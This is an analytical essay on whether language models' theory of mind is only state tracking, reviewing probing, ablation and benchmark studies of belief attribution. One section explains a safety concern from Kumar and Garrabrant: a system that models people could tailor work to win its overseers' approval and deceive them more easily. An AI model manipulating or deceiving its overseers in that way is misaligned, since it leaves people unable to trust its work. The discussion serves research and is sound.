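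Linguists who study meaning usually treat these contexts separately because they support different inferences. If Lois believes that Superman can fly and Superman is Clark Kent, it doesn't follow that she believes Clark Kent can fly. But if Superman flew yesterday, it does follow that Clark Kent flew yesterday. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued instead that all these contexts open a "mental space" where an object can have different properties. Steele and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model handles the contexts separately or in the same way.

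The study used three models with about 3 billion parameters each. A linear probe could read both colours at the final mention of the object. For the painting text in the Qwen model, its accuracies were 96% and 94%, compared with 25% for guessing. The direction that marked "in the film" as opposed to "in reality" also worked for properties such as height and wealth, so it isn't specific to colour.

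For the main test they trained a subspace to switch the answer from the real colour to the alternative one in a single kind of context, then used it on the others. This part of the study covered five of the nine kinds. Random subspaces of the same size already switched 28 to 38% of answers, so the researchers measured transfer against that baseline:

$$\text{transfer index} = \frac{c - r}{w - r}$$

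Here $c$ is the share of answers switched in a different kind of context, $w$ the share switched in the kind used for training, and $r$ the share switched by a random subspace. If $c$ is 0.83, $w$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.37, the index is $0.46/0.63$, or 0.73. An index of 0.7 or more was chosen in advance as the criterion for a shared mechanism. In all three models $w$ was 1, so the table omits it.

| Model | Transfer index | Range over three runs | Answers switched in a different kind of context |
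|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 | 81–85% |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 | 79–84% |

All three averages pass, but only Pythia's passes comfortably, and some runs of the other two fell short. The effect is still far larger than with random subspaces. A subspace trained on the past also worked for the future, which it wasn't trained on, in 81 to 90% of cases.

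The random baseline is high partly because the copied activations can carry the colour as well as the context. Steele and colleagues checked this for paintings in Qwen models by copying activations from a source text with a different colour. The answer changed to the painted colour in the original text, and the source text's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases. This supports the router idea, but they report this control only for paintings.

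Painting is also the partial exception, because subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models. This complicates comparing beliefs with photographs, since paintings are the closest of the nine kinds to photographs. The models may treat pictures somewhat differently from contexts about what is, was or could be the case, but this is hard to tell because the transfer test included only one kind of picture.

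Beliefs, by contrast, didn't stand out. Probes trained on one kind of context worked best on related kinds, such as the past and yesterday, with 89 to 92% accuracy compared with 53 to 76% for unrelated kinds. Probes transferred between belief and the hypothetical no worse than they usually do between unrelated kinds. If the models represented minds in a special way, one would expect worse transfer.

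A more basic worry is model size. Steele, Wen and Han's study of belief ran its interventions on models with at least 7 billion parameters because a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could not reliably keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact. The transfer results come from a Qwen model of that smaller size. It represents both colours, and swapping the right subspace controls which one it gives, but it may not use these representations as a more capable model does.

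### How one shared router fits with two separate ones

The two studies seem to disagree. One finds separate routers for belief and reality, and the other finds a single router for beliefs, hypotheticals and the past. Steele and colleagues reconcile the findings by treating reality as the default. Their shared router selects a version of the facts other than present reality, and the separate router returns the question to reality. The models do treat reality as the default, since they usually complete the bare sentence "The cup is" with the real colour.

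This explanation fits both sets of results, but it doesn't show how well the shared router distinguishes beliefs, pictures and past times. Each text in the transfer test has only two versions of the facts, so a subspace that simply encoded "use the other version" would work equally well for Anna's belief, a painting or the previous day's facts, without identifying which it was. Suppose the keys are in the bowl, Nadia thinks they are in the drawer, and a photograph shows them on the table. A model asked about Nadia's belief or the photograph would have to choose between two alternatives to reality, and "use the other version" would not specify which.

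The closest evidence comes from contexts built out of other contexts. In one text, Alice used to believe one thing about the cup and now believes another. Steele and colleagues found separate routers for her past and present beliefs. Neither router affected answers about the other belief, although both beliefs used the same value slot. They found a similar pattern for a painting of a photograph and for a painting that someone has a belief about. Models can therefore keep several alternatives separate when a text requires it. If past and present beliefs need separate routers, beliefs and paintings may need them too when both appear in one text, but the researchers say this remains open.

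Separate routers for Nadia's belief and the photograph would not by themselves be evidence that the model has a special mechanism for minds, just as separate binding identifiers for two boxes are not evidence of a special mechanism for one of the boxes. They would be evidence only if the router for Nadia's belief worked differently from the one for the photograph or used components that nothing else used.

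Steele and colleagues also found that a model can store the value it reports separately from the value it uses for reasoning. They gave models a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna while red and brown ones go to Ben. In the Qwen model, changing one subspace always changed the reported colour but never changed who received the object. Changing another subspace always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3. These texts contained no beliefs, but if beliefs work the same way, swapping a value could change a model's answer about what Nadia thinks without changing its prediction of where she will look. That could be one cause of the gap between explicit and applied answers that Saxena and colleagues measured.

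### Stated beliefs leave out the inference

The belief texts in the transfer test have the form "Alice believes the cup is green". A model can handle that sentence the same way it handles "In the painting, the cup is green", by storing a colour with a label. It doesn't have to work out what Alice could see, which is the part of belief attribution most likely to involve knowledge about minds. The transfer index therefore supports the strong claim only for stated beliefs, because it doesn't test inferred ones.

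In a smaller experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Steele and colleagues also used paintings and hypotheticals whose colours the text didn't give directly. The model had to infer the painted colour from which of several sources the painting depicted. A subspace trained on beliefs inferred from what someone saw controlled these inferred painted colours almost completely (0.996, where 1 is full control). So the results of the two inferences seem to end up in the same subspace, though the inferences themselves could still be quite different.

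### Outdated beliefs and outdated photographs in one model

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) applied the original photograph comparison to the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Sahin gave the model matched sets of prompts that varied what a character believed, the state of the world and the correct answer. The paper is an undergraduate thesis in cognitive science at Dartmouth College, so it carries less weight than peer-reviewed or replicated work.

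A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation still matched the world. These heads influenced the answer both when the representation was a character's belief and when it was a photograph, although the photograph prompts had no character or point of view. Another group of heads, in later layers, retrieved the answer. Sahin concluded that the model solves false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting mismatches between representations and reality, rather than by reasoning specific to minds or by remembering familiar stories.

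If this holds up, it is the most direct evidence for the strong claim, because it concerns the same heads in the same model and includes the change over time that the painted-cup texts mostly lack. The division into a group that detects the mismatch and a group that retrieves the answer also resembles the division between router and slot, though nobody has tested whether they are the same components. The "belief heads" reported in Pythia and OLMo models are evidence against the strong claim, but they distinguish personal from attributed beliefs and might also respond to photographs if someone tested them.

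The old objection to the photograph task applies here too. A photograph is a true record of the past, so heads that detect that an object has since moved would respond to both photograph and false-belief stories without representing anything as false. Signposts would be a better comparison, as they were for children. A text could describe an arrow that still points to the playground after the van has left for the church, without any character who is mistaken about where the van is. If the same heads influenced answers about the sign, they might still be detecting only that it is outdated, so the researcher should also include a sign that was wrong from the start.

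### The actual world or several versions of it

State tracking, in the narrow sense, means keeping one record of the world and updating it. The parts that these experiments found to be shared instead hold several values for the same object, including its real one, and select the one needed to answer a question. The real value passes through the same slot as the others, but the model selects it with a different router from the one shared by beliefs, hypotheticals and the past.

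A search through a complete history of the world could recover where Nadia last saw her keys, the scene in a photograph and the colour a cup had yesterday, but not the colour of a cup that was blue only in a dream or in Anna's mistaken opinion. Models answer both kinds of question with largely the same machinery, so it can't just be looking up earlier states of the actual world. For beliefs and the other contexts alike, models are best described as keeping several versions of the world separate.

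This counts against the strong claim if "state tracking" means following only the actual world. If the term also covers the contents of paintings and hypotheses, the claim is still tenable for stated beliefs, because no component found so far is used only for minds. The human evidence doesn't settle the question for language models, and it mostly compares beliefs with records of the past, which are only one of the alternatives. I am not very confident in either reading yet.

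Replacing Carol with a camera would help test whether a model uses components specific to minds when it infers beliefs. If the camera records Anna painting the cup blue but is off when Ben paints it red, the recording shows a blue cup, just as Carol thinks the cup is blue. If Carol is looking straight at Ben but is absorbed in a phone call, she may miss the repainting, but a camera would record it. If she sees only the red paint on his brush, she may guess that he repainted the cup, but a recording of the brush would not show a red cup. Components that mattered only for identifying Carol's belief correctly in cases like these last two, where she and the camera should differ, would be specific to minds.

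## Tests that separate state tracking from reasoning about beliefs

Experiments on lookbacks and routers need access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the strongest models don't provide. Another approach uses only the model's answers to belief questions, after something else has done the state tracking for it. The model should get nearly every question right if belief attribution is mostly state tracking, but still make many errors if belief attribution is a separate ability.

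### A program that keeps the records

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues tried this with a system called PDDL-MIND. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a formal notation for actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. For instance, a person must be at a cupboard to open it.

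The system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the story and writes down the starting state in this notation.
2. The model translates the events into a list of actions, such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling.
3. A program carries out the actions in order. It updates the state if an action's preconditions hold and ignores the action if they don't.
4. The model receives the program's record, along with the question, and answers.

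The questions came from three sets. In MMToM-QA, one person moves around a home, and the questions are about what that person believes or is looking for. MuMa-ToM involves several people who act and talk. FANToM consists of conversations that people leave and rejoin, with questions about who knows what. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered correctly. The human scores come from earlier studies.

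| | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| With translated actions, but no program to check them | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| Full system | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) improved by similar amounts with the full system, from 69.4% to 90.9% on MMToM-QA, from 58.6% to 88.6% on MuMa-ToM and from 40.5% to 79.3% on FANToM. Yi and colleagues conclude that low scores on these benchmarks mainly reflect unreliable parsing and state tracking, not limits in reasoning about beliefs.

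Translating the stories added between 16 and 38 points to GPT-4o's scores, and the program added another 5 to 11. A translated story is also easier to track, because it is shorter and every event has the same form, so the two gains don't cleanly separate parsing from tracking.

Having the model write out the states itself is less reliable. When GPT-4o used a method of this kind from Huang and colleagues, its score rose from 41.8% to 63.2% on MuMa-ToM but fell from 61.4% to 36.0% on MMToM-QA.

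### What the program's record contains

Besides tracking the state of the world, the program lists what each person has seen and heard, and it passes those lists to the model after every action. For Nadia's story, such a list would show that she had seen the keys in the drawer but not in the bowl.

Working out who perceived what is the hard part of the belief table, and here the program does it. The results therefore show that GPT-4o answers well when the program tracks both the world and what people perceive, but not that tracking the world alone would be enough. The researchers could test that by giving the model the program's record of places and objects without the lists of what people saw and heard.

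Scores for separate types of question raise another problem for their conclusion.

| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with program | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, beliefs | 85.3 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| MMToM-QA, goals | 43.5 | 85.7 | 51.5 | 89.0 |
| MuMa-ToM, beliefs | 57.8 | 88.7 | 66.7 | 95.6 |

The large gain on MMToM-QA came from questions about goals. Both models already did well on the belief questions without the program, and Claude did slightly worse on them with it. The belief questions in MuMa-ToM are better evidence for Yi and colleagues' view, since both models improved on them by about 30 points.

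A record of what people saw helps with inferring their goals. In one example, Karen opens and closes the fridge and then the microwave, which contains a bag of chips. The question is whether she has been trying to get the chips or a remote control. She saw the chips and left them there, so the remote control is the better answer. GPT-4o had a correct record that listed the chips among the things Karen had seen, and it noted that she hadn't picked them up, but it still chose the chips.

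Yi and colleagues inspected 40 errors that GPT-4o made with the full system, 20 each from MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, the translation treated a kitchen cabinet as a place to stand in, so the program rejected the actions that followed. In the other 27 cases the record was right but the model reasoned badly from it, as it did about Karen. Since the full system got about 12% of questions wrong, they estimate that it got roughly 8% of all questions wrong because of bad reasoning.

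With a sample of only 40, the true share of reasoning errors could plausibly be anywhere from half to four-fifths. Even so, these questions require something besides state tracking and knowing who saw what. This extra requirement is a small part of the total in these benchmarks, which may be due more to the benchmarks than to belief attribution itself.

### From what a character saw to what they believe

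*Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divided the task differently, into working out who perceived each event and working out what those people therefore believe. For the first step, eight models from 2023 and 2024 were asked to label every sentence of a story with the characters who perceived what it described. For the second, the researchers gave the models the correct labels and asked the usual belief questions.

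The models labelled fairly well, averaging 78% accuracy on ToMi, the computer-generated Sally-Anne stories, and 93% on FANToM, but the correct labels hardly helped them reason about beliefs. Jung and colleagues then used the labels to delete every sentence the character had not perceived. The table shows the results for five of the models on ToMi stories with a false belief.

| | Labelling who perceived what | Belief question, story only | Belief question, correct labels added | Belief question, unperceived events deleted |
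|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0 | 78.0 | 72.3 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 99.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6 | 27.7 | 38.4 | 98.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 98.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.7 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 97.0 |

As with Sclar and colleagues' SymbolicToM, deleting the events a character missed leaves only a state-tracking question, which all five models could answer. The models couldn't reliably ignore those events when they were still in the text, even when they were labelled as missed by the character. Jung and colleagues attribute this to weak inhibitory control, the psychological term for the ability to suppress irrelevant information.

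The labelling test requires less reasoning about minds than it seems to, because the prompt stated the rule that characters perceive everything in their own location and nothing elsewhere. A model given that rule only has to track where the characters are. The added labels may also have confused some models, since Llama-3 did far worse with them than without them, so that column probably exaggerates how hard the second step is.

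Deleting events didn't help much with true beliefs, and GPT-4o got only 66% of those questions right. It got 100% with SymbolicToM, which asks where the object is instead of where the character will look for it. The two methods don't filter the stories in exactly the same way, but Jung and colleagues suspect that the wording of the question explains the difference. If so, a question about where someone will look can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the remaining text gives no reason for one. This resembles the bias towards false beliefs in Shapira and colleagues' altered stories.

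*Perceptions to Beliefs* turned deletion into a general method in which the model writes the labels itself, but later work has questioned whether deletion is the right remedy. *PICTURE* (2026) instead proposes telling the model explicitly what a character doesn't know. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) notes that, on several benchmarks, reasoning step by step can make errors worse if a model starts from the wrong perspective.

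*MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether models can judge if a new cue is strong enough to change a character's mind. For example, if Nadia hears keys jingle in the kitchen, she may or may not stop believing that her own keys are in the drawer. The rule for updating the belief table can't determine which, because it only distinguishes perceived events from missed ones.

### One event, two questions

A cleaner comparison asks about beliefs and events in the same story, with the same correct answer. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, built a program called StorySim that generates such stories, and they have since added newer models. Characters walk between rooms and can see where someone goes only if they are in the same room when that person leaves. In the main comparison, Bob, Charlie and Alice meet, and Alice leaves for another room. Charlie later runs into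 her somewhere else, and she then moves again on her own. Each story has 100 events, most of them random. The two questions are:

- Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?

The second question identifies the event to look for. The first leaves the model to work out that this is the event that counts.

Getachew and Saparov ran this comparison between March and May 2026 on GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several Qwen 3.5 models, with 100 stories each. Every model did much better on the question about the event than on the one about belief. GPT-5.4 answered 81 of the event questions correctly, but its score on the belief question differed by only 9 points from that of GPT-4, a much older model. Replacing the people with objects that were moved around hardly changed scores on the event question, except that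 DeepSeek did better.

If the weak claim is right and belief attribution needs state tracking as input, a model should rarely get the belief right when it gets the event wrong. The Qwen models never did this, but GPT-5.4 did it in 10 of the 19 stories where it got the event wrong. Guessing among the six locations would give about three correct answers in 19 stories. GPT-5.4 may have found the answer in another way, or it may have misread the event question, which is clumsily worded.

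The gap between the two questions could also arise because the belief question is nested, in that it is about what Bob thinks Charlie thinks, while the event question is not. Getachew and Saparov report no matching comparison for this experiment with a simple belief such as Bob's own. People can answer StorySim's belief questions, at least in principle, since twelve students who had not seen the task before averaged 96% on them.

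On simpler stories, where the question is just where Bob thinks Alice is, the models seem to pick the wrong past event rather than confuse belief with reality. In runs from October 2026, the most common wrong answer from GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was the first room where the two characters had met. A model that confused belief with reality would have named the room where Alice really was. In many of their failures, the models gave no location. GPT-4 often replied that it lacked information, and DeepSeek-R1 often reached its length limit while still reasoning.

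### Scores of newer models

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tests newer models on 1,800 questions that involve beliefs about beliefs. It reports these scores from September 2026, for runs without extended thinking:

| | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 59.4 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 45.6 |
| Story filtered to one character's perspective | 57.6 | 59.2 | 40.8 | 40.7 |
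| HOPTRACE, the paper's own method | 71.2 | 70.4 | 72.9 | 72.3 |

Filtering brought much older models close to 100% on ToMi, but it didn't help here and made two of the models worse. This is probably because nested beliefs depend on more than one person's view. Deleting the events Bob missed leaves a record of what Bob knows, but the model must still work out which of those events Bob knows Charlie saw. Extended thinking might raise the scores, so they are better evidence of what remains difficult than of the models' best possible performance.

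Progress on FANToM has been much clearer. The strictest score counts a set of questions about the same information only if a model answers every one correctly. GPT-4 had the best model score in 2023, 12.3%. In a 2026 run on 174 of the 870 sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The human score on this measure is 87.5%. Yi and colleagues treat this figure as an average over single questions. If it is the strict score, people are further ahead of their system than their comparison suggests.

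Some of the remaining errors on FANToM are failures to track who was present. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, treated a man who joined a conversation late as knowing what the others had discussed before he arrived. In other cases, GPT-5.5 was too strict and counted a listener as knowing something only if the listener had acknowledged it.

At least one answer marked wrong may reflect a mistake in the benchmark. Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. When Nina arrives, Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. A model answered that he thinks she does know, because he has apparently mistaken her for Elena. Tracking who was in the room is enough to reach the official answer, but the model's answer arguably shows a better understanding of what Collin believes.

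### Objects first, beliefs later

If state tracking were sufficient for belief attribution, a model that had learned to track objects should also pass false-belief tests. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) examined when each ability appears during training by testing checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia models on the 192 passages that Trott and colleagues wrote to test GPT-3.

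In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he watches or while he is out. The original question is where David thinks the wine is or where he goes to get it. Rivière and colleagues added questions about where the wine was at the start and at the end, who put it in the garage and who moved it to the fridge.

The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned to answer questions about the wine's location earlier than the belief questions, and generally answered them more accurately. Only this model and the 7-billion-parameter version rose above chance on the belief questions, and they did so late in training. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model stayed near chance, as did every Pythia model, including one with 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 to 5 trillion for OLMo 2, so answering belief questions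 above chance seems to require both a large enough model and a lot of training text.

In an August 2026 study, Drożdż and Heilbron tested the same two families on tracking objects. In their stories, someone tidies a room and moves things between a box, a bag, a basket and a drawer. Pythia's accuracy rose steadily with size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The smallest OLMo 2 model scored 88.5%. Replacing familiar objects with invented words changed accuracy by no more than 3 points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go where.

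Pythia-12B and the smallest OLMo 2 model therefore tracked objects well without doing better than chance on false beliefs. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different stories. Drożdż and Heilbron also scored a model by whether it preferred a correct continuation to an incorrect one, and in several of their published examples the incorrect one names a place that isn't in the story. A model could get these right just by favouring words already in the story. The comparison within OLMo 2 13B is more reliable because all the questions are about the same passages.

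This order of learning fits the weak claim, but it doesn't refute the strong claim that belief attribution is only state tracking. A false-belief story requires a model to keep two locations for one object, so it may just be a harder tracking problem, and models tend to learn harder problems later. To rule this out, researchers would need equally hard questions that don't involve beliefs, such as where an outdated inventory lists the wine. If models learned to answer those long before they could answer questions about David, difficulty would no longer explain the delay.

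OLMo 2 13B also made mistakes that are hard to explain if it keeps a separate record for each character. Marta moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is. But when the text continued "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model leaned towards the garage, and more so in versions where David had missed the move. The model may have detected only that someone in the story was mistaken, the kind of signal that a router for "use the other version" would carry. It also tended to name Marta instead of David as the person who first put the wine in the garage.

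Part of the late improvement may also be a change in bias. The model suddenly got better at stories where David had missed the move and "goes to get" the wine, and at about the same time it got worse at stories where he had watched the move and "thinks" the wine is somewhere. A general shift towards answering with the object's original location would produce both changes. Rivière and colleagues found that later training to follow instructions further improved accuracy on the first kind of story, while accuracy on stories with "thinks" stayed about the same.

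### From beliefs to actions

The belief table leaves out desires, which a model also needs to predict actions. In November 2024, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o has a single model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions (*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, 2026).

In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt includes what is in the containers, what Jason thinks is in them and which fruit he likes. GPT-4o has to predict which one he will open. Walking to the basket makes sense only if Jason thinks the box has no fruit he likes and the basket has some. That is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so always answering "box" is right 85% of the time.

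GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with rules that use beliefs, desires and distance, and less well with simpler rules that omit some of these. Muchovej and colleagues then translated every case into a second setting, in which Jason visits a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Action and romance films replaced apples and oranges, and waiting replaced walking. Because each case has an exact counterpart, a model that reasons from general principles should give matching answers in both settings.

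| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| Action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, from an action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, from an action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from an action | 0.39 |

GPT-4o's answers about beliefs were the most consistent across the two settings. But the prompts also stated what was really in the containers or which films were showing, so GPT-4o could have achieved this consistency by reporting these facts as Jason's beliefs, without any understanding of how his beliefs relate to his actions. The result therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4o handles beliefs well and has trouble mainly with desires.

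The last test was whether GPT-4o's predictions agreed with its explanations. If a model predicts actions from mental states, Bayes' rule determines how it should infer a mental state $m$ from an action $a$ and the other mental states $n$:

$$P(m \mid a, n) \propto P(a, n \mid m)\, P(m)$$

GPT-4o's inferences didn't fit its own predictions well. A more lenient test checked whether GPT-4o would predict an action from the mental state it had inferred from that action, and it was inconsistent here too. Neither test compares the model with people, so GPT-4o can't fail merely because it reasons differently from them. However, Muchovej and colleagues expected nearly perfect agreement and did not check whether people would achieve it.

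GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4o, does well on a different test of using beliefs in action. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can plan and act to make someone else believe something. The differences it reports on false-belief tasks imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded. GPT-5 can therefore use beliefs in at least one kind of task, but this may not carry over to other settings, since GPT-4o also looked competent until Muchovej and colleagues moved the same problem from a room to a film festival.

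## Attempts to remove belief attribution and what else is lost

Some AI safety researchers would like capable systems that don't model people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons. One is that human approval of a system's work is stronger evidence that the work is good if the system doesn't model people. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network and human experts review it. If the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good to the experts probably is good. If it also models people, the design may merely suit the experts' judgement. Another reason is the risk of manipulation. A system that can predict what people will overlook can deceive them more easily, and a small mistake in building it might be enough to make it do so.

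Kumar and Garrabrant also thought human models would be hard to avoid, because information about what is useful comes largely from people, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. They concluded that AI designers should model people either very well or not at all, and should decide early.

They used "human models" to mean models of people's preferences and approval as well as their beliefs, so removing belief attribution would meet only part of their concern. Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, but a system trained on people's approval could learn which designs people approve of without representing anyone's beliefs.

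### From shared machinery to inseparability

Even if the middle claim is right and belief attribution uses the same components as state tracking, it might still be possible to remove belief attribution without removing state tracking. Similarly, a spelling checker can't work without the program that stores the text, but that program still works if the checker is deleted.

Let $S$ be the components a model needs for state tracking and $B$ those it needs for belief attribution. Disabling anything in the overlap, $S \cap B$, damages both abilities. Disabling only components in $B \setminus S$, which are needed for belief attribution but not state tracking, should damage belief attribution and leave state tracking intact. This is possible whenever $B \setminus S$ isn't empty, however large the overlap. What else is lost then depends on what other tasks the model uses those components for, such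 as answering questions about photographs or hypothetical situations.

In Nadia's story, removing belief attribution would mean removing the condition that updates her entry in the table only when she perceives an event. The model would still follow every move, but it would answer "the bowl" both when asked where the keys are and when asked where Nadia thinks they are.

Some models, such as Pythia-12B, already track objects well without passing false-belief tests. But Pythia-12B is weak by current standards, and it never acquired the ability to pass those tests. Removing that ability from a model that can do both is a different problem.

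Whether belief attribution can be removed without damaging other abilities may also depend on whether researchers remove neurons or directions in activation space. A single neuron can take part in many computations, so removing the neurons used for one ability may damage another, even if the two abilities use different directions.

### Switching off units that respond to belief stories

Tsvilodub and colleagues borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain regions involved in thinking about minds. They gave language models texts that call for such thinking and control texts that don't. They recorded every layer's output vector at the last token before the answer, then tested whether each coordinate, which they call a unit, differed between the two kinds of text.

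One set of texts contrasted stories about desires and false beliefs with four kinds of control: outdated photographs and other records, descriptions of people, descriptions of things, and events with a hidden mechanical cause. In one control, a transit agency changes a bus's departure time after printing the schedule, and the question is what the printed schedule shows. Three other sets covered irony and deceit, decisions in games about money, and harmful intentions. GPT-5 wrote 100 texts of each kind, modelled on those used in brain-imaging studies.

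The researchers used these sets to derive eight ways of selecting units. They set the selected units, at most 1% of the total, to zero in 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For comparison, they also zeroed an equal number of "least active" units, the ones that responded most alike to both kinds of text.

The table shows regression estimates of how much accuracy fell. Such regressions normally use a log-odds scale, on which a fall of 0.25 would take a model from 70% accuracy to about 64.5%. An asterisk means the 95% range clearly includes zero.

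| How the researchers selected the units | Fall on theory-of-mind tests | Part of that fall beyond the effect of the least active units | Fall on language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight ways | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13* |
| Beliefs and desires, all controls pooled | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.20* |
| Beliefs and desires, each control separately | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.18* |
| Decisions in games | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
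| Harmful intentions | 0.19 | −0.11* | 0.08* |

On average, removing the least active units did about three quarters as much damage as removing the selected ones, so most of the effect in the first row is general harm. Removing the units selected with belief stories had a more specific effect, but it did not come close to eliminating the ability. A fall of 0.34 would take a model from 70% to about 62%. Removing the units selected with games lowered theory-of-mind scores the most, but it was also the only removal in the table that clearly lowered scores on the language tests, which covered grammar and whether one sentence follows from another.

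Tsvilodub and colleagues then gave 13 of the models 670 questions from the boxes task. With most ways of selecting units, including both ways based on belief stories, accuracy fell more on entity tracking than on the theory-of-mind tests, and it usually fell less on analogies. They suggest that reasoning about minds may rely partly on entity-tracking mechanisms.

This is the most direct evidence that removing belief attribution would harm state tracking. The result is more striking because the photograph controls, such as a question about an old bus schedule, also require keeping an earlier state apart from the current one. Comparing belief stories with these controls should therefore have cancelled out some of the tracking they share. In the pooled comparison, a unit could still qualify because belief stories differed from another kind of control, such as a description of penguins. The stricter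 comparison required a difference from every kind of control, and entity tracking was again harmed the most.

However, the boxes task may be more fragile than a short story with two possible answers. Removing several random sets of units would help test this. The method is also crude, because a direction in activation space usually has a small component in many coordinates, so setting one coordinate to zero disturbs every direction that uses it. Removing units could therefore impair both belief attribution and entity tracking even if they depend on different subspaces.

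Earlier attempts had found less. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models and found units whose removal ruined performance on language tests but, according to Tsvilodub and colleagues, no strong evidence of units for theory of mind. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) followed this up in 11 language models, using 10 false-belief and 10 false-photograph stories. Removing the 1% of units that stood out most did not lower scores on three false-belief benchmarks significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones.

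The small number of stories is probably part of the reason. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 131,000 such units, so the top 1% is about 1,300 units. With only 20 stories used to select them, many will be there by chance. Jamaa and colleagues also selected units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Removing those units lowered belief scores more than removing the units selected with belief stories. This would be expected if models tend to fail belief questions whenever they lose the ability to handle difficult problems.

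### Neurons for social and other reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable result for separation with another method. They studied neurons inside the feed-forward networks of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as whether Ali had won or lost a competition when the question was how he felt. They scored each neuron by

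$$(z - z')\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are its activations on the two versions and $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial z$ measures how strongly the answer depends on it. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the changed detail and also affects the answer.

The top 0.1% of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks were of the same kind and by 3.0% when they were not. To test what the neurons do, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the other version of each problem and measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

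| Neurons for | Fall on other tasks of the same kind (points) | Fall on tasks of other kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | below 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Tasks of the same kind also share vocabulary, which could explain some of the overlap. But vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the finer divisions, because GPT-2 showed only a division between language and everything else. GPT-2 represents the meanings of social and physical words but can't do the reasoning tasks.

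Of the neuron groups, removing the social one did the least damage to its own kind of task, so most of the social ability survived. Only two of the nine social tasks concerned beliefs or goals, and the others dealt with emotions, relationships and norms. None of the tasks tested was like the boxes task. The closest were short Python programs that assign values to variables, which were classed as formal reasoning. Performance on other kinds of task fell only slightly, which suggests that a model can lose some social reasoning without losing much of its ability to follow a program.

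However, Han and colleagues looked only at feed-forward neurons. The known circuits for tracking objects in boxes consist of attention heads, and lookbacks also work by attention. Belief attribution and entity tracking could therefore use different neurons but retrieve their answers through the same heads. It would be a closer comparison to score a pair of stories that differ only in whether Nadia saw Tom move the keys alongside a pair about boxes.

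### A few parameters that matter to belief tests

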